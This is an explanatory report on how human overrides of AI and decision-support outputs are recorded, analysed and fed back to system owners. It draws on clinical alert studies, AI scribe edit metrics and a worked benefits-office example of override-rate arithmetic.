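# How human overrides of AI outputs reach system owners, and who answers for a system's overall performance

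## What is an override, and why does it matter beyond the single case?

An override occurs when a person rejects, changes or ignores an AI output that was meant to guide or make a decision. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-drafted report, or a loan officer might approve an applicant whom a credit model scored as too risky. According to the literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers still disagree about what human oversight of AI should consist of, but they agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of it.

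An override corrects one case but doesn't change the system. The same error will recur in the next similar case unless someone who can change the system or the surrounding work learns of the correction. This concern predates current AI. In guidance from 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to analyse their staff's overrides of models.

### The people and organisations involved

The *reviewer* is the person who sees an AI output in a single case and can accept or override it. The reviewer usually works for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The *supplier* builds the system and provides it to others. The EU's AI Act has close equivalents. The supplier's is the "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One organisation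 can be both supplier and deployer, as when a public body builds a tool for its own staff.

The Act does not define *system owner*, yet most of what follows an override depends on one. The system owner is the named person or unit that has authority to change, restrict or withdraw the system and is responsible for how it performs. Organisations can easily assign the responsibility but forget the authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manager who has the title but neither understands the system nor can change it, and treats this as a failure of accountability. The problem is harder when the system comes from a supplier, because the deployer's owner can restrict or suspend it but only the supplier can rebuild the model.

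*Aggregate performance* means how well the system and its reviewers together do across all cases, counting errors that nobody caught. The AI Act defines "performance" more narrowly, as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The difference matters because a mediocre model with alert reviewers can produce better decisions than a good model whose reviewers accept everything.

### A hypothetical benefits office

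Suppose a benefits office uses a statistical model to recommend a monthly payment for each claimant, and its 40 reviewers override 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations they handle each month. The average reviewer then sees 250 recommendations a month and overrides 25.

Of the 1,000 overrides, 300 share one cause. The record that reaches the model lacks an income field, so the model treats the claimant as having no earnings and recommends too large a payment. The reviewer finds a payslip among the scanned papers and lowers the payment.

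Each reviewer meets this error in seven or eight of 250 files a month, alongside 17 or 18 overrides that have nothing to do with income. To the reviewer it looks like a normal part of claims work, because the reviewer can't see that 39 colleagues are making the same correction. Across the office, the error accounts for three in every ten overrides, and anyone who sorted the month's overrides by cause would find it in an afternoon.

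The labour wasted on 3,600 identical corrections a year probably matters less than the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch three out of four, the model is making 400 errors a month, and 100 claimants a month receive too much money and may later face a demand to repay it. Override records don't include those 100 cases. Adding the income field would prevent all 400 errors, while review at the present rate stops only 300.

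In this office a person sees every recommendation. Elsewhere a deployer may send people only the outputs that a model marks as uncertain, and no reviewer would then see an error that the model makes confidently. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Its experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers at work, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

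### Rejecting, modifying and ignoring

A reviewer who *rejects* a recommendation discards it and decides otherwise, for example by refusing a claim that the model recommended paying. A reviewer who *modifies* it keeps part and changes the rest. A reviewer who *ignores* it decides without using it.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for learning from clinicians who accept, modify or reject AI recommendations, and argues that a modification is the most informative of the three responses. It shows what the person preferred, suggests that the recommendation was roughly right, and shows in which direction to improve it. If a reviewer in the benefits office lowers 600 euros to 450, the difference is minus 150. If three hundred modifications all lower the amount, that pattern is a clue to the cause before anyone has read a comment. Singh and colleagues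 work for a company with a live deployment in chronic care, but they have not yet reported a validation of the framework, so the argument rests on its logic for now.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that classing people's responses to advice as yes or no misses much of what they do. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they made treatment decisions for real patient cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with advice from a statistical model. The model had been trained on past patients' records to recommend one of 25 combinations of five intravenous fluid levels and five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each recommendation had two parts, so a clinician could follow one and adjust or delay the other, a pattern the researchers called "negotiate". Other clinicians accepted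 or refused each recommendation whole ("consider"), accepted some part of it in every decision ("rely"), or let it affect none of their decisions ("ignore").

Ignoring is the hardest of these to detect, because a clinician who pays no attention to the model may still choose the treatment it recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues could identify such clinicians by listening to them reason, but a log that stored only the recommendation and the final decision would show agreement. Similarly, if a reviewer in the benefits office never opens the recommendation but reaches the same figure from the papers, the log will record an acceptance.

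### How an override differs from an appeal and a shutdown

In an appeal, a person affected by a decision challenges it after it has been made, whether the mistake began with the model or with the reviewer. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people a related right to obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right is separate from an appeal, but a claimant will often need the explanation to argue an appeal well.

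Appeals can alert a system owner to errors that reviewers let through. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations let people appeal outcomes and use that feedback when evaluating the system. But appeals can miss overpayments, because the 100 claimants whom the benefits office overpays each month have no reason to complain until the office asks for the money back.

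A shutdown affects the whole system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, lists it separately from the power to disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular situation. The next point lets a person halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The next claimant still faces the same model after an override, but after a shutdown the office needs another way to process 10,000 claims. Because a stop is so disruptive, NIST's *Manage*, the playbook section on responding to risks, advises organisations to set thresholds for deactivation, keep backup systems ready and investigate the root cause afterwards.

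Many useful actions fall between overriding a single output and shutting the system down. For example, the benefits office could keep the model for most claims but stop using it for claims from people in work. No reviewer has the authority to order that change.

### From one correction to a changed system

Seven steps lead from a correction to a change in the system: record, count, diagnose, decide, change, check, and report back to reviewers. FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance for banks and other financial firms from an open-source foundation, describes much of the same process. The seven steps are based more on what logically has to happen than on tests of what works. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, found gaps and open questions in how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, along with repeated calls for guidance.

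The reviewer's correction first has to leave a record of the case, the output, the action and the reason, with room for the outcome later. If reviewers only type the right payment into the payments system, the claimant gets the right money but the office learns nothing. Someone then has to count the records across all forty reviewers and group them by cause. Otherwise, each reviewer knows only about their own seven or eight odd cases.

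To *diagnose* is to find out why people overrode the output, and a count alone cannot settle that. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes, each of which calls for a different response:

- The reviewer knows something that the system does not, so the system needs better inputs.
- The reviewer has the same information and judges it differently, which is direct evidence about the quality of the recommendation.
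- The reviewer agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act, so the recommendation itself may need no change.
- A rule of the institution takes precedence, and the system needs to take account of the rule.
- The reviewer lacks the skill or confidence to carry out a correct recommendation, and needs support.

People rarely label their overrides by cause, so an analyst has to infer the cause from patterns. The missing income field is an example of the first cause. If an office retrained the model on the 300 corrected payments without diagnosing the cause, it could make the problem worse. The model would still have no income data, so it might learn to recommend lower payments for anyone who resembled those 300 claimants, including people who earn nothing.

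After the diagnosis, somebody with authority must decide what to do, because an accurate diagnosis changes nothing if it reaches only people without that authority. The owner might add the field, move the affected claims to manual processing, take the matter to the supplier or accept the error rate for now. The decision also filters the feedback, since reviewers make mistakes too. NIST's framework uses the term "adjudicated feedback", meaning that someone weighs the feedback before it alters a design.

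The *change* need not be to the model, because an improvement may also mean adapting an organisation's procedures, as NIST's playbook points out. Here the repair is a line on a form and a link between two databases. If the owner decides on a repair but nobody carries it out, the same 300 corrections will be needed again next month.

The office then *checks* whether the repair worked. Overrides for missing income should fall from 300 towards zero, but they would also fall if tired reviewers stopped opening payslips. To tell the difference, the office also has to examine a sample of accepted recommendations.

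The last step, to *report back*, is easy to drop because it looks like a courtesy, but dropping it damages the first step of the next round. FINOS warns of feedback fatigue, which sets in when the effort of giving feedback outweighs its perceived effect. Participation declines, and the remaining records may no longer be representative. A more immediate risk in the benefits office is that a reviewer who has not heard about the new field may keep lowering payments out of habit, underpaying claimants whose income the model now counts.

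### Who answers for the case, and who answers for the system

An override raises two questions of responsibility: who answers for this case, and who answers for the system over all cases?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw nearly the same line. *Real-time oversight* means halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before harm occurs. *Systemic oversight* means retraining or redesigning the system, or changing the task and the organisation around it, often using data from days or weeks of use. They add a *compliance* layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their radiology example, a radiologist sees a wrong finding and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern across patients, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports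 to the vendor. One person may hold several of these roles, and a radiologist who corrects a report can also flag the problem to the people who oversee the system.

EU law similarly divides the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor how the system operates, and must inform the supplier and suspend use when they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. These duties do not apply yet. A separate annotated edition of *Article 26* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

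Answering one question well does not answer the other. Even if all forty reviewers in the benefits office do their jobs properly, the model will still be wrong 400 times next month. Conversely, a manager who watches only aggregate performance may see a satisfactory average while a particular family goes without money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that managers who supervise this way discover individual harm late.

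Naming more people does not solve the problem by itself either. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Reviewers are in a worse position if an organisation asks them to answer for the whole system, because they see one file at a time and cannot add a field to a database.

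## What is recorded when a person changes an AI output?

An override record should let someone who never saw the case work out what went wrong. Ten fields are enough for most purposes. The table shows them for one claim in the benefits office, where the model received no income figure and recommended 600 euros instead of 450.

| Field | Entry for this claim | What nobody can tell if it is missing |
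|---|---|---|
| Case state | Income field empty; payslip on page 4 of the scanned papers | Whether the reviewer had information that the model lacked |
| Output | Pay 600 euros | How far wrong the model was, and in which direction |
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether an update introduced the error or removed it |
| Confidence shown | High | Whether the model errs when it is confident, and whether the display discourages checking |
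| Reviewer action | Modified | Whether the reviewer adjusted the recommendation or threw it out |
| Replacement | Pay 450 euros | What the reviewer thought the right answer was |
| Reason | Code: information missing. Comment: payslip in scans, not in income field | Which of several possible causes lies behind the change |
| Reviewer role | Claims officer, six years in post | Whether overrides come from disagreement or from inexperience |
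| Time taken | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Whether the reviewer studied the file or clicked through it |
| Later outcome | Audit after 90 days confirmed 450 euros | Whether the override was right |

The case state has to be a copy of the data the model received at the time. If the office stores only a claim number, an analyst who opens the claim a month later will see the income that the reviewer has since added, and will probably blame the model for an error caused by missing data.

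The model version matters most when an error appears suddenly. If the missing-income overrides began in the week the office installed version 3.2, the update is the first thing to check. If they began months earlier, someone should look at the claim form. For a generative system, the entry should also include the standing instructions to the model, since changing their wording can alter the output even if the model stays the same.

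Time taken is probably the weakest of the ten. Someone who spent three minutes and 40 seconds on a file may have read the payslip carefully or taken a phone call partway through. An analyst can learn more from very short times, because nobody can check a stack of scanned papers in four seconds.

Real formats often record less. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for connecting hospital record systems to outside decision-support services, requires each feedback message to include the recommendation's identifier, whether the clinician accepted or overrode it, and the time. A reason code and a comment are optional. The message has no value for "modified" and no fields for what the clinician did instead or for the later outcome. The supplier can look up the model version from the identifier only if it kept its own log. When a clinician ignores a recommendation, the hospital system sends nothing, partly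 because the clinician may still act on it. If the benefits office used a message like this, its supplier would learn that somebody overrode a recommendation at 10:05 but might never learn that the right figure was 450.

Singh and colleagues define a fuller record for their clinical framework, covering the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the patient's later outcome. It has no field for a stated reason because they plan to infer the reason from patterns across many records. Legal logging duties overlap with all these lists, but a log that meets a legal duty may still have too little detail to diagnose problems with the system.

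### Reason codes and free text

A reason code is quick to choose and easy to count, but it covers only the reasons the menu's designers anticipated. People can explain any reason in free text, but this helps only if they take the time to write it and someone else reads it.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two hospitals in Riyadh where rule-based software checked each prescription. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the software generated 4.4 million alerts, and physicians overrode 95.2% of them. After each override, the physician had to pick an entry from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text. About four in five menu entries gave no reason for the override, since 37.7% were "no overridden reason selected" and another 43.4% were "physician approved override", which only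 repeats that an override took place.

Much of the problem is the menu of codes. Several codes name who decided ("pharmacist clinical judgement") and others state that someone had reviewed the interaction or the allergy, but none lets a physician report that the alert was wrong. This gap was serious in these hospitals because duplicate-drug alerts made up almost 80% of the total, and a physician could set off several of them by making up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths.

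Physicians entered free text for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsensical, such as a single "S", a row of Cs, or "Gjgfh". Physicians seem to have typed these just to clear the prompt. A few of the other entries were useful. One person wrote that a patient was struggling with refills due on different days and had therefore received all the prescriptions at once, which would explain the alert when no menu code could.

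The physicians may well have had good reasons that they didn't write down. Two clinical pharmacists assessed 307 overridden alerts and judged 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. The sample heavily overrepresented rare alert types, so this figure does not describe the hospitals as a whole. But the pharmacists used the patients' health records to make their judgments, which suggests that a good copy of the case state can partly make up for an empty reason field.

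A US study of a single alert had much better results with comments. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a rule-based alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, used in 15 primary care clinics during a randomised trial. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert proposed a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept, defer or give a reason for overriding. The alert fired 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times.

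In 650 of those overrides, the doctor chose a code for repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart or discussing the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues read these as sensible grounds for delay, but the codes record what the doctor planned to do more than why. A doctor might choose "will review chart" because they doubt the recommendation or simply because they want to start the appointment.

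The 98 comments were more specific. Some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, citing "white coat syndrome" (blood pressure that rises only in the clinic) or writing "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). Others objected to the interruption, and one asked in capital letters to remove an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. A third group thought the decision belonged to another doctor, with comments such as "Not PCP" (primary care physician). A system owner would respond differently to each complaint. If the patient really has no kidney disease, the selection rule is wrong. The owner can move an alert that comes too early to later in the visit, or change who receives it if it reaches the wrong doctor.

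The same study shows why the replacement field matters. Doctors who saw the alert placed orders in line with its advice more often than the comparison group did (49.9% against 34.6%), although they seldom signed those orders inside the alert. Some had apparently overridden the alert and then followed its advice through the normal ordering screen, and a log of clicks alone would count those cases as disagreement.

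Doctors could also press "remind me next visit", which required no justification. They did so 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred again at the next visit. Samal and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors were short of time or were avoiding giving a justification, and the same doubt will arise with any button that takes less work to use than the others.

Volume may explain part of the difference in comment quality. The Riyadh software produced about 4,700 alerts a day, while the kidney alert fired 1,243 times in a year. The two settings differ in so many other ways that this can only be a guess.

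Free text can also expose a fault that the designers did not know about. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case in which an alert recommended insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept overriding it with the comment that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers traced the comments to a logical error that made the alert miss some earlier doses. A code such as "not appropriate" would have recorded the disagreement but not the reason for it.

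But somebody has to read the comments. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 of them in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues had two physicians and GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, summarize the comments on eight alerts, then asked five experts to rate the summaries without knowing their source. The experts found GPT-4's summaries more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5 against 2.7) and about equally clear and accurate. A summary that scores 3.4 may still miss topics, and one of them could be the insulin error. Even so, language models have made free text much less work to use, which weakens the main argument for relying on codes alone. The benefits office would probably do better with a short menu of codes, including one for "the recommendation is wrong", and an optional comment than with either method alone.

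### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues name five causes of override: context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability. Most of their examples concern an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug for heart failure. The third column below gives a hypothetical counterpart from the benefits office.

| Type | Clinical example | Benefits office | Part of the system to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient reports not taking a medicine, and the chart does not show it | The payslip is in the scans but not in the income field | The data that the model receives |
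| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | A reviewer with the same figures treats the claimant's income as seasonal | The model's recommendations |
| Workflow | The doctor has no time to counsel the patient today and will do it next week | The payment run closes in ten minutes, so the reviewer pays last month's amount | Staffing, timing and tools; the model can stay as it is |
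| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | An office rule freezes payments during a fraud check | The local rules that the system takes into account |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to avoid risk | A new reviewer has never applied the self-employment rules and passes the claim on | Training and support for reviewers |

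Reviewers choosing from a menu based on the five types would label only some of their overrides correctly. They might readily select "a rule required it", but they are much less likely to select "I did not know how to do this", especially if the menu also offers a more respectable option such as "referred to specialist".

An analyst can infer the type of override from who overrides what. In an invented example from Singh and colleagues, experienced doctors override the heart-failure recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. A rate that falls so steeply with experience suggests that less experienced staff lack confidence in carrying out the treatment. If experienced doctors had overridden it just as often, the recommendation itself would be the more likely problem. In the benefits office's case of the missing income field,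 by contrast, reviewers of every level of experience would make the same correction, and each file would contain a payslip.

An analyst can use this method to separate inexperience from disagreement only if the reviewers differ in experience. The method also assumes that the experienced staff are usually right, but they may share a bad habit. Before anyone acts on an inferred type, it seems wise to pull twenty of the files and ask the reviewers what happened.

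### Counting corrections to text and code

The benefits model produces one number, so a correction is easy to see. But a reviewer can change a drafted letter in a dozen places, so the office needs to measure how much changed.

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a draft into the final version. Suppose the office also uses a generative model to draft letters, and the reviewer changes "You will receive 600 euros because you have no earnings" to "You will receive 450 euros because you have earnings." The edit distance is two words, with one substitution (450 for 600) and one deletion ("no").

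The *share of text retained* turns that distance into a percentage. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the formula that one supplier uses for its AI scribe, a generative tool that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations:

share retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)

The corrected letter has nine words, so the share retained is 1 − 2/9, or 78%. Another reviewer might miss the error but want a friendlier tone, and write "We will pay you 600 euros because you have no earnings." That takes two substitutions and one insertion, and the letter now has 11 words, so the share retained is 1 − 3/11, or 73%. On this measure, the cosmetic edit is larger than the one that prevents an overpayment. The share can also be negative when a reviewer shortens a draft drastically. Cutting ten words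 to three takes seven deletions, so the share retained is 1 − 7/3, or −133%.

An *acceptance rate* is the share of presented outputs that are accepted, and for text it depends on what counts as accepted. Taylor and colleagues studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months of 2024. For technical reasons, the supplier could provide the share of text retained for only 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of those notes unchanged, and in three-quarters of them they changed no more than 21.9% of the words. The acceptance rate is therefore 15% if only unchanged notes count as accepted, but 75% if notes with up to 21.9% of their words changed also count.

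The amount of editing also depends heavily on the editor. In the Davis pilot, each physician's average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that 13.5% of clinicians edited far more heavily than the rest and were probably restructuring whole drafts. At Davis, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, although the typical draft in both specialties received the top quality score from its physician. The specialists' figures come from only 21 notes and 26 ratings, but they suggest that heavy editing does not necessarily mean the draft was bad.

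Someone has to read the edits to learn what they were for. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 passages. Clinicians had changed details of tests, procedures and other orders in 40.0% of the passages and medication details in 27.3%, but language style in only 7.2%. One edit changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", correcting the dose of an epilepsy drug. The eight people who classified the edits reached only moderate agreement (0.568 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

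Even an edit to a clinical fact may not be correcting a model error. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they change drafts. Many described fixing wrong words or statements that the tool had attributed to the wrong speaker. They also added detail that insurers require before they will pay, and softened diagnoses to protect themselves legally. If a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to", the draft and the edited note look the same whether the draft was overconfident or the clinician was thinking of a future lawsuit.

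Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, propose counting changes in *atomic edits*. An atomic edit is the smallest textual change that follows from one intention, so a reviewer who changes a dose in three places for one reason makes one atomic edit. The researchers classify each edit by whether it alters clinical content, whether it reflects a personal preference, and whether the model's inputs support it. An edit is *ungrounded* if it draws on information or judgment from outside those inputs, such as a laboratory result that arrived after the model wrote the draft.

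One study of 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe estimates that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which supplies such a tool, and outsiders cannot check the data. If the estimate is roughly right, a large part of what clinicians add is closer to the missing payslip than to a mistake in reasoning. Only the case-state field can separate the two kinds of edits, which is critical if anyone wants to train a model on them.

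Software teams can also measure overrides that happen after they accept an AI output, because the code remains in use. A coding tool, or *agent*, proposes a change in a pull request, and the team accepts the change by merging it. A later *revert*, which undoes the merged change, is a delayed override. Other later changes are weaker evidence of an override, because developers also rewrite good code when they add features.

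Researchers measure how long lines of code written by AI agents last before someone modifies them, and compare this with lines written by people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines lasted somewhat longer when each pull request counted equally. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment someone was 17% less likely to modify an agent's line than a human's.

Results like this depend on how one counts. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 open-source projects and varied nine choices, such as whether to count lines or pull requests, and whether renaming a variable counts as a modification. For tools that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference from human code but not its direction. For Devin, an autonomous agent,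 the result depended on those choices. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people or tools modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. After the researchers allowed for that, only three comparisons still showed earlier modification, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

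Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked why developers had changed the code. Labels assigned by simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels and made it seem that developers modified Devin's code for different reasons than code written by people. Labels from language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people's labels agree with each other, and the difference disappeared when these labels were used. An organisation that sorts its override comments by keyword could find a false pattern in the same way.

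### The cost to reviewers and the risk of surveillance

Explaining an edit adds to the time a person already spends reviewing a draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, and reports that few studies measure this burden.

In the Davis pilot, the extra work was a short survey on the quality of individual drafts, which took physicians a median of 38 seconds. The project team asked each physician for 20 ratings and sent regular reminders, but received 356 in total, a little over half of what it had requested. These physicians were volunteers and early adopters, so ordinary staff would probably submit fewer.

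At 38 seconds per override, each reviewer in the benefits office would spend about 16 minutes a month on 25 explanations, which seems reasonable. At the same pace, the physicians in Riyadh would have needed roughly 45,000 hours to explain 4.2 million overrides. A hospital with that many overrides should reduce the number of alerts before it asks for better reasons, or ask for reasons on only a small random sample of overrides.

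Compulsory prompts can cause harm. In the kidney-disease study, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have ordered a drug by mistake from inside the alert. One patient noticed that a visit summary listed a blood pressure drug they had never taken. Google PAIR's design guide *Let users give feedback* recommends persuading people to give feedback, instead of requiring it, by telling them how it will change the system.

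Willingness also depends on how else the employer uses the records. An override record with a name, a time and an action is also a record of someone's work. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for trends in notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that they are checking less carefully. This is a sensible safety measure, but a manager could use the same numbers to rank staff.

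Singh and colleagues would go further and score each clinician's capability in each clinical area from 0 to 1. Their method estimates the score from how well the trained model predicts that clinician's choices. A clinician who often has knowledge the model lacks would be hard to predict and could receive a low score even when their choices are right. Singh and colleagues propose testing the trained model against patient outcomes, which might expose some of these mistakes, but the framework still rates clinicians' competence using data they supplied to correct AI outputs.

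Reviewers who expect such a rating can protect themselves by accepting more recommendations and writing less. We don't know how many would do so, but even a modest shift would remove the records that the system owner most needs. Comment boxes can also collect material that nobody meant to store. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to filter out entries that looked like passwords.

The benefits office could find its missing income field without knowing who made any of the 300 corrections, because the reviewer's role and the case state are enough. But to notice that one reviewer accepts every output, it has to link that person's records. It could do this by giving each reviewer a pseudonym, provided it keeps the list matching pseudonyms to names away from line managers and sets out in advance when anyone may consult it.

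## What does an override rate say about a system?

Reviewers at the benefits office override 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations a month, a rate of 10%. This rate depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well the reviewers check it, so it is a poor guide to the performance of either. It is easy to calculate from override records, and managers often use it to grade the model or the staff.

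### How two very different systems produce the same rate

Three quantities determine the rate:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override by mistake.

The override rate *O* adds the justified overrides to the mistaken ones:

O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

After review, some payments are still wrong because reviewers accepted a bad recommendation, and others are wrong because reviewers changed a good one. If every justified override supplies the right answer, then:

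final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table applies both formulas to two hypothetical versions of the benefits office.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong (e) | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override (d) | 91% | 21.7% |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override (f) | 1% | 5% |
| Justified overrides per 10,000 cases | 910 | 651 |
| Mistaken overrides per 10,000 cases | 90 | 350 |
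| **Override rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Wrong payments after review | 180 | 2,699 |
| **Final error** | **1.8%** | **27%** |

Claimants in System B are 15 times as likely to get the wrong amount as those in System A, yet both offices would report the same 10% override rate. That rate alone can't show how often the model is wrong, how often reviewers correct its errors, or how often they change correct payments. In principle, a 10% rate could come from a perfect model whose reviewers wrongly change one payment in ten, or from a model that is always wrong and whose reviewers catch one error in ten.

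The final-error formula slightly overstates reviewers' accuracy because it assumes they correct every error they catch. If System A's reviewers replaced one in ten of the errors they caught with another wrong figure, the final error would rise from 1.8% to 2.7%. The formulas also treat every output as either right or wrong, which suits a payment better than a drafted letter.

### Auditing accepted cases and planting known errors

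The quickest way to tell the two systems apart is to check cases that nobody overrode. An auditor draws 200 accepted recommendations at random from each system and works out each payment from the papers, preferably before seeing the model's figure. The expected share of accepted cases that are wrong is e(1 − d) ÷ (1 − O), which is 1% in System A and 26% in System B, so the auditor should expect about two errors in A and 52 in B.

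A sample of 200 is large enough to tell these two systems apart but too small to detect finer differences. If the auditor finds two errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or between 11 and 320 wrong payments a month across 9,000 accepted cases. With 52 errors, the interval is about 20% to 33%. Even if the auditor finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 135 wrong payments a month.

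If the auditor also checks a sample of overrides, the office can estimate all three unknowns. About 91% of overrides would prove justified in System A and 65% in System B. In System B, justified overrides are then 6.5% of all cases (65% of the 10% overridden), and missed errors are 23.5% (26.1% of the 90% not overridden). The model's error rate is the sum of the two, 30%, and reviewers caught a little over a fifth of those errors.

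The office can measure the reviewers more directly with known-answer test cases. It inserts recommendations it knows to be wrong into the normal queue and counts how many they override. The software vendor Kovrr, in *Human in the loop: how to tell review is real*, calls this the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. If the office plants 50 errors in each system's queue, reviewers should catch about 46 in System A and 11 in System B.

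Those tests work less well for estimating the model's own error rate. In principle the office could plant correct recommendations too, measure f, and solve the first formula for e:

e = (O − f) ÷ (d − f)

But 11 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 36%. Even if the office knew that f was exactly 5%, its estimate of System B's error rate would range from 16% to 77%. When reviewers catch few of the errors, auditing accepted cases is a much better way to estimate the model's error rate.

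Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Any reviewer would stop a payment of 60,000 euros, so planting one doesn't show how many reviewers would open the scanned payslip. The errors should also vary in difficulty. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients would need urgent care. The researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. In a live office, someone has to remove each planted case before the money goes out.

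### High rates: bad alerts or overloaded staff

A high override rate may mean that the system is usually wrong, or that reviewers have stopped paying attention to it. Assessing individual overrides, as two pharmacists in Riyadh did, can help distinguish between these explanations.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of conventional prescribing alerts about problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses. Across the studies, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Assessors compared the overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

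Both ends of that second range come from a single type of alert. The 29.4% is for alerts about doses for patients with impaired kidneys, while the 100% is for allergy alerts in outpatient care. The most useful comparison is within one of the included studies, by Nanji and colleagues. Clinicians there overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney-related alerts, which is practically the same rate. Assessors judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. (The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts and overlooks this result.)

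The allergy alert probably needs a narrower trigger, since clinicians were nearly always right to override it. The kidney alert seems to have flagged real problems, so switching it off because of its 78% override rate could be dangerous. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would treat the two alerts alike.

Assessors in these studies generally called an override "appropriate" if the clinician's reason met agreed criteria and fitted the guidelines, so "will monitor" could be enough. They agreed closely with one another (0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but people can agree closely even when the criteria are too lenient. An "appropriate" rating also doesn't show whether the patient later came to harm.

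Overload can raise the override rate even when individual alerts are sound. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received nearly 1.3 million rule-based reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, between January 2010 and June 2013. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

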